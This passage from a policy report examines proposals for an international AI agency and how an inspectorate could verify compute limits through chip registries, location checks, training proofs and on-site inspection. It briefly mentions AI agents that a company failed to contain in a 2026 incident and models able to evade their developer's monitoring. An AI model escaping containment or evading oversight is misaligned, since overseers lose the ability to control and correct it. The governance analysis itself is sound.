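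The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual model for assessing evidence. Its scientists review published research, report what it shows and how certain the findings are, and leave policy to governments. The UN already has a similar scientific panel for AI, made up of 40 researchers, which released its first assessment this year, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*. The IPCC takes several years over each major assessment, which would be far too slow for AI. Companies also keep much of the best evidence about frontier models to themselves, a problem that climate scientists mostly do not have.

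Setting standards means agreeing on how to test a model, what counts as an incident, or how well a company must protect a model from theft. ICAO sets standards for civil aviation. The main international standards organisations had published 117 AI standards by June 2024, up from 3 in 2018, according to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The report also found that words such as "fairness" and "safety" still had no agreed definitions. An agency would probably help more by making the existing standards consistent than by writing new ones.

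Somebody then has to check whether countries and companies follow the standards. ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) assess governments, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also sends inspectors into nuclear plants. The organisation that Trager and colleagues propose would assess governments, whereas Belfield's IAIA would check companies and data centres directly, though Belfield considers the two approaches points on a spectrum.

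In an emergency, states need somewhere to report trouble and a way to meet quickly. The World Health Organization (WHO), for example, collects warnings of dangerous outbreaks. Governments adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents only five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, partly because the IAEA already existed and could host the negotiations.

The IAEA also helps countries use nuclear technology in power stations, medicine and farming, and in return they promise not to build weapons with it. An AI agency could offer computing power, training or models on similar terms. Many governments would value this, since in 2024 none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country. But an organisation that promotes a technology may be reluctant to police it. The United States broke up its Atomic Energy Commission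 in the 1970s partly for that reason.

An agency could also do research itself. CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, pools money, staff and machines from its member states. Rishi Sunak favoured this model for AI in 2023, as UK prime minister. A joint laboratory could study safety problems that companies neglect. If it also trained frontier models, it would compete with companies that spend billions, and another body would have to audit it.

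### Four legal routes

States could give most of these functions to any of several kinds of organisation. The organisation's legal form affects how quickly states can create it and how much it can require of them.

| Route | How states create it | Who votes | Who pays | Can it bind a state that refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly body, such as the AI panel | A resolution | All UN members, one vote each, on creating it and on its mandate | The UN budget and voluntary contributions | No |
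| Specialised agency, such as the WHO | A treaty, then an agreement with the UN | Usually one vote per member | Members, on an agreed scale, and voluntary contributions | No |
| Autonomous treaty body, such as the IAEA | A treaty | All members in a yearly conference, and a smaller board | Members, on an agreed scale, and voluntary contributions | No, but it can report a member's violations to the Security Council |
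| Club outside the UN, such as FATF | A political agreement | Members, usually by consensus | Members | Not legally, but it can make refusal expensive |

A General Assembly resolution is the quickest way to create an agency within the UN. The Assembly used one in 2025 to set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, companies and researchers. No country has a veto in the Assembly. But its resolutions are only recommendations to states, so a body it created could ask a company or a government for test records but could not require either to provide them.

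A treaty can give an organisation powers over the states that ratify it, but it takes longer. Governments signed ICAO's founding treaty in December 1944, and it took effect in April 1947. They ran a provisional organisation in the meantime, an approach that supporters of an AI agency could copy. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and it opened in 1957. At that pace, an AI agency proposed today would open in mid-2030.

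The difference between a specialised agency and a body like the IAEA matters less than what members have agreed to. Specialised agencies have a formal link to the UN through its Economic and Social Council, while the IAEA reports to the General Assembly and, on serious violations, to the Security Council. Joining either kind of organisation does not mean accepting inspections of everything. The IAEA's inspectors get most of their rights from separate safeguards agreements. According to the Advisory Body, 182 states have signed comprehensive safeguards agreements.

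Clubs of countries can start small and change their rules easily. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, and in 2009 the G20 created the Financial Stability Board, which watches for risks to the whole financial system. FATF's lists put real pressure on non-member countries, which have little say in the rules.

Only the UN Security Council can legally bind a state without its consent. In 2004 it ordered every country to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. It could in principle order every country to report serious AI incidents. However, the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom can each veto its decisions, so the Council could impose rules on Kenya or Brazil but not on the United States or China.

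### From OpenAI's proposal to the UN's answer

OpenAI's leaders put forward the best-known version of the idea in May 2023. They wrote that something like the IAEA would eventually have to oversee any AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The agency would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said the following month that he would favour such an agency, but that only member states could create it. The Pope and several academics made similar calls. Belfield, who supports the idea, admits that nobody offered a substantive plan at the time and that critics attacked the suggestion.

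In October 2023 Guterres appointed the High-level Advisory Body, a group of 39 experts who served in a personal capacity. Its terms of reference included considering a new international agency. In its final report, published in September 2024, the body wrote that "we do not currently recommend establishing such an agency". It argued that the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and that member states had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. It also wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

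They recommended seven smaller steps instead:

- an international scientific panel on AI
- a policy dialogue between governments and others, twice a year
- an exchange where standards organisations would compare definitions and find gaps
- a network of centres to train officials and researchers
- a global fund to help poorer countries get computing power, data and models
- a framework for sharing and trading training data
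- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the rest

The panel and the dialogue now exist, and UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance* describes their launch. The argument for including every country was strong. The Advisory Body examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries had joined all of them, while 118 had joined none.

The Advisory Body did not rule out an agency for good. If the risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might need an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce. The report lists what it might do, including setting safety standards, investigating incidents, checking that states keep their obligations, and coordinating emergency responses. It also names three developments that could justify starting formal negotiations:

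- the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain
- the use of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", which the members said did not exist in 2024

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI failed to contain its agents, but it could still deactivate the main model, and investigators know where the agents came from. A reasonable person could see the incident as a sign that systems nobody can contain are now a real prospect, or as evidence that companies can still regain control.

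The Advisory Body advised waiting until the risks were clearer, but its members partly recognised the weakness of this advice, warning that a response might come too late if states waited for a threat to emerge. To address this, they proposed that experts monitor the risks and warn governments. That works only if governments can build an agency quickly after a warning, and the IAEA took more than three years to set up.

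Some people close to the Advisory Body have since drawn different conclusions. Its co-chair, Carme Artigas, still opposed an international agency in November 2024 (Burleigh, 2024, *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn't want an international agency*). Chesterman and Hall, who were both involved in the Body's work, now think the scientific panel and the dialogue should be only the beginning. They argue that AI is advancing faster than governments can legislate, and that most countries cannot regulate frontier models alone. But they want an agency with far fewer powers than the one OpenAI described in 2023.

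### The main designs

Belfield's agency, the IAIA, is one of four connected institutions. National laws would come first, requiring companies to notify the government before a frontier training run and, in time, to obtain approval for both training and release. The IAIA would harmonize these laws, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the most advanced AI chips only if the IAIA had certified its regulation. The United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models in a joint project. Belfield expects all this to take years or decades, and would build the agency from the existing network of AI safety institutes.

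As Belfield openly states, the design assumes that progress in AI comes mainly from more computing power, so a country that wants frontier models needs the chips. Belfield assumed that a frontier training run used 10²⁶ operations in 2024 and expected this to reach about 2 × 10²⁹ by 2030. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below even the 2024 figure. Chips are still a strong incentive because companies also need them to run models for customers, but they no longer distinguish frontier developers from others as clearly as Belfield hoped.

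*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is much stricter. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which the drafters believe would kill everyone. Countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. They would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency, which could refuse permission if it did not get enough access to the data. The agency could later pause a run that produced worrying behaviour. Smaller runs would need no approval.

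The drafters took the agency's structure from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). All members would meet at least once a year, with one vote each. A 15-member Executive Council would take most decisions, with five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for elected countries. No member would have a veto. Exceptions to the ban would need a two-thirds majority, or ten votes, so the elected members could in theory grant one even if all five permanent members objected. Members would pay on a scale based on UN contributions.

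Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips. Members would also promise to help, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to stop outsiders from developing superintelligence. In their notes, the drafters point out that gathering chips in a few places makes them easier to attack in a crisis, citing the strikes on Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025. They deal more directly than Belfield does with states that refuse to join, but their solution could start a war. They acknowledge that countries might not trust an agency with this much power, and suggest that the United States and China could begin with a treaty between themselves.

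OpenAI's proposal has become more modest. In May 2026 the company supported a body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relied on a Bloomberg report. This body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk deployments. In July Sam Altman again called for an American-led forum, in the *Financial Times*. Chesterman and Hall noticed that he did not mention the UN. A forum that included both countries could deal with the most dangerous models, which the UN panel and dialogue have no power to do. But China has proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization, as the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) describes, and may not want to join a body led by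 its main rival.

| Design | Main work | Likely first members | Power over companies | Pressure on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chesterman and Hall | Evidence, standards, training, information | A coalition of willing states | None | None |
| Belfield | Standards, monitoring, sharing benefits | Countries with AI safety institutes | Audits, later inspections | No advanced chips |
| *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Stopping superintelligence | Any state, including the five permanent Security Council members | Can refuse or pause training | No AI chips, possibly force |
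| OpenAI (2026) | Benchmarks, information, policy on risky deployments | The United States, China and other leading governments | None reported | None reported |

The researcher Mark Robinson suggests starting with an agreement between the United States and China, possibly by 2028, on the use of AI in nuclear command. A wider agency would follow. The agreement would test whether the two countries could cooperate at all, though it would not cover commercial models.

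In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that it is possible to constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit. Their argument builds on Just Security's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), which presents mutual restraint as the rational choice for both countries. In the two-country game described earlier, mutual restraint was stable only when a country was penalized for breaking it. Verification matters because a violation must be detected before it can be penalized.

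### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Supporters of an agency often compare AI to older dangers. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, cite nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as risks that the world has already learned to govern. Belfield answers three common criticisms of the comparison with nuclear weapons.

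Critics, including Nabil in 2023, say that countries do not agree about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear weapons. Nabil added that even the experts were divided on long-term risks. Belfield replies that testing will produce the missing evidence. This is partly right, since a test can show two governments that a model is able to break into a power grid. But they may still disagree about whether to ban the model or buy it.

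The second criticism is that uranium is physical and AI is software. Belfield accepts that this is true of a finished model, but argues that the process of creating one needs expensive chips and a great deal of electricity. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the nuclear goods that countries control. So an agency might be able to monitor large training runs, but it could do very little about a model once people had downloaded it. The Advisory Body also expected AI weapons to be cheap to build and easy to hide, unlike nuclear weapons.

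Some critics also call the IAEA a failure. Belfield disagrees, and the agency's growth supports that view. Its safeguards first covered only research and small power reactors but are now extensive, and it has 178 member countries. The superintelligence treaty proposal takes a more mixed view of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the IAEA's safeguards support. It says the treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, and North Korea left. All four have nuclear weapons, and whether the treaty counts as a success depends on how many such exceptions the world can survive.

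### One agency or several linked bodies

Nabil opposes any single agency for AI because the technology raises different kinds of problems. Autonomous weapons are an arms control issue, facial recognition is a civil liberties issue, and poorer countries' lack of access to AI is a development issue. Each needs different experts and rules. A dispute over weapons could also delay work on hospital software if the same organisation handled both.

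UN members disagree even on narrow subjects. In late 2023, when they voted on their first resolution on autonomous weapons, a non-binding one, five countries opposed it, including India and Russia, and eight abstained, including China, Israel and Turkey. Nabil therefore wants existing UN organisations to handle AI within their own fields. For instance, the International Telecommunication Union could do more on technical standards, and other bodies could advise developing countries on their laws.

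This argument is convincing against an agency for everything that involves AI, but much weaker against one for frontier models only. Belfield would concentrate on the five to ten largest developers, and most of the problems on Nabil's list would stay with other organisations.

Dividing the testing of frontier models by subject would also duplicate work. The same model may be able to help a terrorist grow a virus, to break into a bank and to evade its developer's monitoring. If the WHO tested for the first and two other organisations tested for the rest, all three would need access to the model, secure computers and people who understood how models behave in tests. Evaluators are already scarce, so it makes sense to put this work in one organisation.

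Some functions should still be separate. Scientists who assess the evidence will be more credible if they do not also write or enforce the rules, which is why the IPCC is separate from the climate negotiations. It is harder to decide whether to separate sharing benefits from inspection. Combining them gives countries a reason to accept inspectors, as it did for the IAEA, but also gives the agency a reason to overlook violations by countries it is helping. A separate fund could pay out only to countries that the inspectors had cleared, which would keep the incentive without giving both jobs to the same managers.

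The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* shows how several bodies could work under one treaty. A council would take political decisions, a commission would give scientific advice, an agency would set and monitor standards, a laboratory would do joint research, and another body would settle disputes. Low-risk AI would need no international regulation, while higher-risk systems would need licences based on common standards. Only the joint laboratory could develop very high-risk systems, and nobody could build the most dangerous ones until adequate safety measures existed. States could set up the commission and the standards agency first and add the laboratory, the most expensive part, later.

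### Which functions need every country

The warning system needs to include as many governments as possible, because any government outside it will hear about an attack late. Joining requires little of a government, which mainly has to name an office that answers the phone at night. The response may involve far fewer countries. If a dangerous model is running in three data centres in two countries, those two governments have to act, and the others mostly need to know what is happening.

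Benefits should also be open to every country, including those that don't pay for them. A fund that helped only the founders' allies would give other countries little reason to accept the founders' rules.

Broad membership in a body that assesses evidence adds more trust than knowledge. A few countries could probably write an equally good scientific report, but a government that had no part in choosing the authors might dismiss it. The UN panel already meets this need, so a new agency would not have to repeat its work.

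Standards can start with a smaller group. The countries that run AI safety institutes have most of the relevant experience, and Chesterman and Hall argue that waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis. They would let a coalition begin without the United States and China, although they consider both indispensable in the long run. The members would need to admit others on fair terms, because the standards will also affect countries that only import AI. Joint research needs even fewer countries. Nabil thinks that technologically advanced, like-minded states would run a laboratory better than the UN could.

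For an AI inspectorate, which countries join matters more than how many. Even with 150 members, it would achieve little on frontier models without the United States and China, since an inspectorate of those two alone could cover most of the leading companies today. The number of members would matter more if cheaper methods let many more countries train dangerous models.

A permanent ban on superintelligence would have to bind everyone capable of breaking it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has remained useful with four nuclear-armed states outside it, but the superintelligence treaty rests on the belief that a single exception could be fatal. If that is right, the ban's effectiveness would depend on its members' ability to detect a secret project anywhere in the world.

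## What an international inspectorate could verify

Treaty verification is how states check that others are keeping an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes verification a key part of its plan because the main parties do not trust one another. The usual model is the IAEA, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

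### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

The IAEA calls these checks safeguards. According to the IAEA, they work roughly as follows:

1. A state declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of each facility that will hold it.
2. Inspectors compare the facility's accounts with the state's reports, and then count or measure the material themselves.
3. They put tamper-proof seals on material and install cameras, so that they can tell between visits whether anyone has moved it.
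4. If the state's information and explanations are not good enough, the agency can carry out a special inspection.

Inspectors' findings go to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries and can report a violation to the UN Security Council.

The second step is bookkeeping:

missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 30 kg and ships out 20 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find 104 kg, then 6 kg is missing, though some of that may be measurement error or residue in the pipes.

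Inspectors judge whether a gap is serious by comparing it with the "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount with which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the form that sustains a chain reaction, and uranium is highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235.

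The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. Plutonium metal would take 7 to 10 days, the plutonium in used reactor fuel 1 to 3 months, and low-enriched uranium 3 to 12 months. Inspectors visit more often where a state could move faster. For highly enriched uranium, the goal is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in July 2025.

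These numbers are partly political. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. By that standard, the 6 kg missing from the plant would be more than enough for a bomb. If the IAEA adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, though Moore describes it as chronically underfunded. Even so, everyone knows what inspectors are counting and roughly how much of it is dangerous.

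### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

A state can declare some of its material accurately and hide the rest. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but IAEA inspectors concentrated on checking whether its declaration was correct and could not tell whether it was complete. The agency uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme only in 1991, after the Gulf War.

The IAEA began a reform programme in 1993, which led to the Additional Protocol of 1997. In states that accept the protocol, inspectors can take environmental samples outside declared sites, because traces of nuclear material can reveal hidden work. They can also enter any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already inspecting there.

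In North Korea, detection worked better than enforcement. In 1992, IAEA inspectors' measurements did not match the country's account of its plutonium, and North Korea then refused them access to two suspect sites. The agency's Board found North Korea in violation and informed the Security Council. North Korea later expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in 2006, tested a bomb. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists readiness to return, if asked, as one of the agency's aims.

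Iran is an example of both problems. An Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors then confirmed violations, the Security Council imposed sanctions, and Iran accepted strict limits and extra inspections in a 2015 deal. The United States left the deal in 2018. Inspectors verified that Iran kept to the limits for a time, but it stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, according to the IAEA (2025).

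After the June 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities, inspectors lost track of material they had previously counted. By November they had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, but the IAEA (2025) was still asking for access to the attacked sites and to Iran's enriched uranium, whose status it said needed urgent attention.

In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) stresses that the IAEA cannot punish anyone and depends on the Security Council and the major powers. Better instruments might have exposed Iraq's programme earlier but would have made little difference in North Korea, where governments already knew about the violation.

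### What AI inspectors could count

An AI inspectorate would first have to choose what to count. The table compares five candidates.

| | Can inspectors count it? | Can outsiders see it? | How hard is it to hide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Yes, if each has a serial number | No, and unlike plutonium they emit no radiation | Hard by the ten thousand, easy by the hundred |
| Data centres | Yes | Large ones, from their heat and power use | Hard for large ones, while small ones resemble any computer room |
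| Training runs | Only with access to logs or chip records | Power use shows that chips are busy, but not with what | Developers can split or disguise them |
| Model weights (parameters) | No, because anyone with a copy can make more | No | Easy, since they fit on a few disks |
| Capabilities | No, testers have to measure them | Only if outsiders can use the model | Easy while the model stays inside the company |

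Governments worry about AI capabilities, which are among the hardest things to verify. Most proposals for an AI inspectorate start instead with chips, which are much easier to count but provide only indirect evidence of danger.

### A significant quantity of computing power

The closest thing to 8 kg of plutonium would be enough chips to train a frontier model. The number depends on how many operations the training takes, how fast each chip is and how much of its speed the developer can use:

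chip-days = operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × share used × 86,400)

There are 86,400 seconds in a day. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, on chips that can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and spend 40% of that on useful work, the result is:

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A developer could do the same amount of computation with about 29,000 chips in 100 days or 290,000 chips in 10 days. The significant quantity of chips, unlike that of plutonium, therefore depends on how long the owner can keep them running unnoticed. Inspectors would have to notice about 29,000 missing chips if they visited every 100 days, or about 8,000 if they visited once a year.

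A site with 29,000 chips is hard to hide. If each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the site needs about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes use.

Inspectors could account for chips as they do for nuclear material at a plant. Suppose a country declares 400,000 chips at the start of the year, buys 150,000 and scraps 20,000. It should then have 530,000. If it is secretly using 30,000 of them elsewhere, inspectors would count only 500,000. The missing chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 96 days.

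If a country listed 530,000 chips but 30,000 of them were not where it said they were, inspectors could discover this without counting every chip. They could pick 50 serial numbers at random from the list and ask to see those chips. The chance that all 50 would be in place is (500,000 ÷ 530,000)⁵⁰, or about 5%, so this check would expose the gap about 95% of the time.

A country could cheat in ways that the IAEA already knows from nuclear plants, such as borrowing items from another site for the day of the inspection or replacing them with dummies. Inspectors would need serial numbers that nobody could forge, and they would have to visit several sites at once. They would also want proof that scrapped chips no longer worked.

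All of this becomes harder as the limit falls. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists several limits proposed for international agreements, most of them much lower than those in American law. The table shows how many chips it would take to reach each limit in 100 days, under the same assumptions as before.

| Limit (operations) | Who proposed or adopted it | Chips needed for 100 days |
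|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | California | 29,000 |
| 10²⁵ | The EU and the campaign group PauseAI | 2,900 |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | 290 |
| 10²³ | Tolga Bilge | 29 |
| 10²¹ | Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil | Fewer than one |

A single chip could reach the lowest limit in a month. The draft superintelligence treaty sets its ban at 10²⁴ operations, and a run of that size on 290 chips would draw about 0.4 megawatts, less than many factories. The smuggling network that American authorities broke up had moved at least $160 million worth of chips, or about 5,300 at $30,000 each. That many chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a year and a half, and one of 10²⁴ in less than a week. Counting chips could therefore work for a treaty that limits only the largest projects, but not for a near-total ban.

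### Why a chip count says less than it seems to

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If they cut the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 3,200 in two years. Kaplan's figures on Anthropic's 2026 models show that frontier models can already fall below 10²⁶ operations.

A treaty could lower its limit to keep up, but it would then cover more small sites that inspectors could not find. The limit would also have to change quickly. Some researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues suggest that member states review it yearly, while others suggest revising it every couple of months. Few treaty bodies could manage the faster schedule unless members let technical staff set the limit.

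Developers can also spread training over many places. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. The computers training one such model, INTELLECT-1, exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, so their traffic would not stand out. Another analysis found that the developers of BLOOM, a 2022 model, could in theory have disguised its training as 58 separate jobs. It is still unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the most advanced ones. If they can, inspectors might have to find 40 one-megawatt sites instead of one 40-megawatt site.

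The count also leaves out much of what happens after the main training run, including what a model gains from more computing time to answer. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new task, typically takes less than 1% of the computing power used to train the original. A developer could train a large model in secret, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays below the limit.

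An inspectorate could check how companies divide their computing power instead of counting training runs. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as an example, that companies use at least 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research that others can see. Auditors with extensive internal access would check these shares. This avoids arguments about what counts as a single run, but the remaining 5% could still be a lot of computing power. A company with 500,000 chips would have 25,000 left over, enough for 10²⁶ operations in about four months.

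### Which hardware tools exist

Some of these gaps might close if chips could report how they had been used. Ansari reviewed and rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring chips, verifying claims about their use and enforcing limits. The ratings are Ansari's judgement of published work, so they could miss secret progress by chip makers or intelligence agencies. The table gives the main examples.

| Readiness | Examples | Main weakness |
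|---|---|---|
| Usable now | On-site inspection, power monitoring, cloud companies' billing records, trade data | Billing records miss privately owned chips, and power use does not reveal purpose |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registry, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers | Countries and suppliers have to cooperate |
| Needs research | Meters on the chip, proof of training, off-switches | No working version that would withstand attack by a state |
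| Speculative | Training that starts only when several governments approve it with cryptographic keys | No prototype |

A chip registry would record each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction. This is feasible because so few factories make these chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants made the more advanced kinds, and only three companies made the most advanced. Chips sold before the registry began would be harder to track, since inspectors would have to start from each country's own declaration. They could compare that declaration with manufacturers' sales records.

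Location checks work because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. A trusted server sends a question that only that chip can answer, using its secret key, and times the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer unless somebody has extracted the key. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

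A meter on the chip would count operations directly. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters for this, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. One proposal would put 10,000 security blocks on each chip, with about 40,000 transistors each, which would take up about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that blocks this small would have enough room for protection against physical attack.

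Another design seals a separate processor in a case with the chip. The processor would check the chip's work and erase its own secrets if anyone opened the case. The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but say early versions may have to compromise on security.

### Proofs that reveal little else

Companies and governments would like to show that they have obeyed a limit without handing over their models. A zero-knowledge proof can convince others that a statement is true, for example that a training run stayed below 10²⁶ operations, without revealing anything else. Such proofs are far too slow for a whole frontier run.

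A more practical idea is for the developer to save copies of the model at regular points during training. An inspector picks a few stretches between these points at random, repeats the training and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. This requires the developer's data and model, so the researcher Yonadav Shavit has suggested doing it on neutral computers that both sides trust. Researchers have not yet shown that the method is secure against a determined cheat. It would also confirm only that a declared run happened as described. A country could prove everything about that run and still carry out a second one on undeclared chips, much as Iraq did with nuclear material.

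Some chips can already confirm what software they are running, using a protected area that even the owner cannot read. Ansari reports that this does not yet work across many AI chips at once, and a frontier training run needs thousands.

There may be little time to build the more ambitious tools. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread, so work that began now would finish between 2032 and 2034. Chip making is concentrated enough that a few governments could insist on new designs, but Ansari thinks this concentration could weaken by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one.

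Ansari considers on-site inspection, power monitoring and chip registries well suited to a treaty. These methods are ready or nearly ready, and they are the most similar to the IAEA's own. Ansari also concludes that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature, which is true of meters, proofs and off-switches but not of these three methods.

Ansari recommends holding chips to the same standard as the IAEA's seals, under which tampering should leave evidence an inspector can find later. The chips don't have to be tamper-proof, because although a state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protection on one chip, doing this to thousands would be very expensive. The standard would not help if every chip had a secret weakness built in at the factory, which Ansari considers the more serious threat from states.

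### Inspectors inside the companies

Human inspectors could do much of the verification that hardware cannot do yet. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would work alongside staff, question them, and have read-only access to internal messages, code and records of computing use. AI agents could help them search the records. They could then check compliance with rules that counting chips cannot verify, such as a limit on how long AI agents may do research on their own.

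The proposal needs no new technology, but it would expose many secrets. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept outside access to model weights and training processes. The proposal's reply is that AI companies protect their secrets so badly that rival states can steal most of them anyway. This is not very convincing, because a government that fears theft may want to tighten security before it lets in foreign inspectors. The proposal makes a better argument about hidden projects: inspectors could compare chip makers' sales records with the chips in declared data centres, then use satellite images and electricity data to look for the rest.

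Other arms agreements show what states have been willing to accept. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five cases, including the IAEA. Under the 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors constantly monitored some of each other's facilities and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. Its successor, New START, relied on periodic visits, perhaps because constant monitoring was expensive. Russia stopped the inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later. Both countries said they would respect the treaty's limits, but neither could fully verify that the other was doing so.

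The chemical weapons treaty has the strongest provision for finding hidden sites. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of another member, which cannot refuse it. The inspection can begin 12 hours after notice, and the treaty organisation's 41-member council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes. An AI treaty could use the same rule for a suspicious warehouse with a large power supply. But the rule does not guarantee enforcement. Syria continued to use chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and Russia protected it with vetoes in the Security Council.

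The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret programme with more than 50,000 staff. Western governments learned how large it was only when senior scientists defected, beginning in 1989. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, partly because it thought a cheat could still hide work at undeclared sites. Small AI projects could be hidden in much the same way, because they need only ordinary buildings and equipment.

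People with inside knowledge exposed the Soviet programme, as they did Iran's. An AI inspectorate would therefore need a safe way for employees to report hidden projects, as well as ways to count chips.

An inspectorate would also have to attract good staff. Wasil and colleagues quote a 1946 American report's warning that a purely policing job "does not appeal to the imagination". Engineers who can recognise a disguised training run could earn far more at an AI company, so an agency that also did research would probably recruit them more easily.

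### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of these works express doubt that anyone could simply copy the IAEA. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) sets out the critics' case in detail.

Critics argue that AI has no scarce material like plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers already move them across borders, and China is working to make its own. Restricting chips also gives others a reason to find substitutes.

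The critics add that AI is too general for this kind of control. Nuclear technology's main strategic use is in weapons, while the chips that train a dangerous model can also run a bank's software or help to design medicines. An inspectorate, they say, would spend most of its time inspecting harmless work. Like Nabil, they would rather improve existing institutions.

Nuclear weapons also have a clear threshold, since even one old bomb changes a country's position in the world. An AI model's value increases gradually with its performance, and an old model gives a country little power. This is a good reason to doubt that any number of chips could serve as a threshold the way 8 kg of plutonium does. The 29,000 chips in the example are enough for a training run of a certain size, but nobody can say that the resulting model would be dangerous.

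Defenders reply that chips are scarce enough, because a country cannot easily build a factory for the most advanced ones and the supply chain has the bottlenecks Belfield pointed out. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, thinks that with enough preparation, verifying an AI treaty could become no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have managed. Hatz adds that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it shows which nuclear methods would not work for AI.

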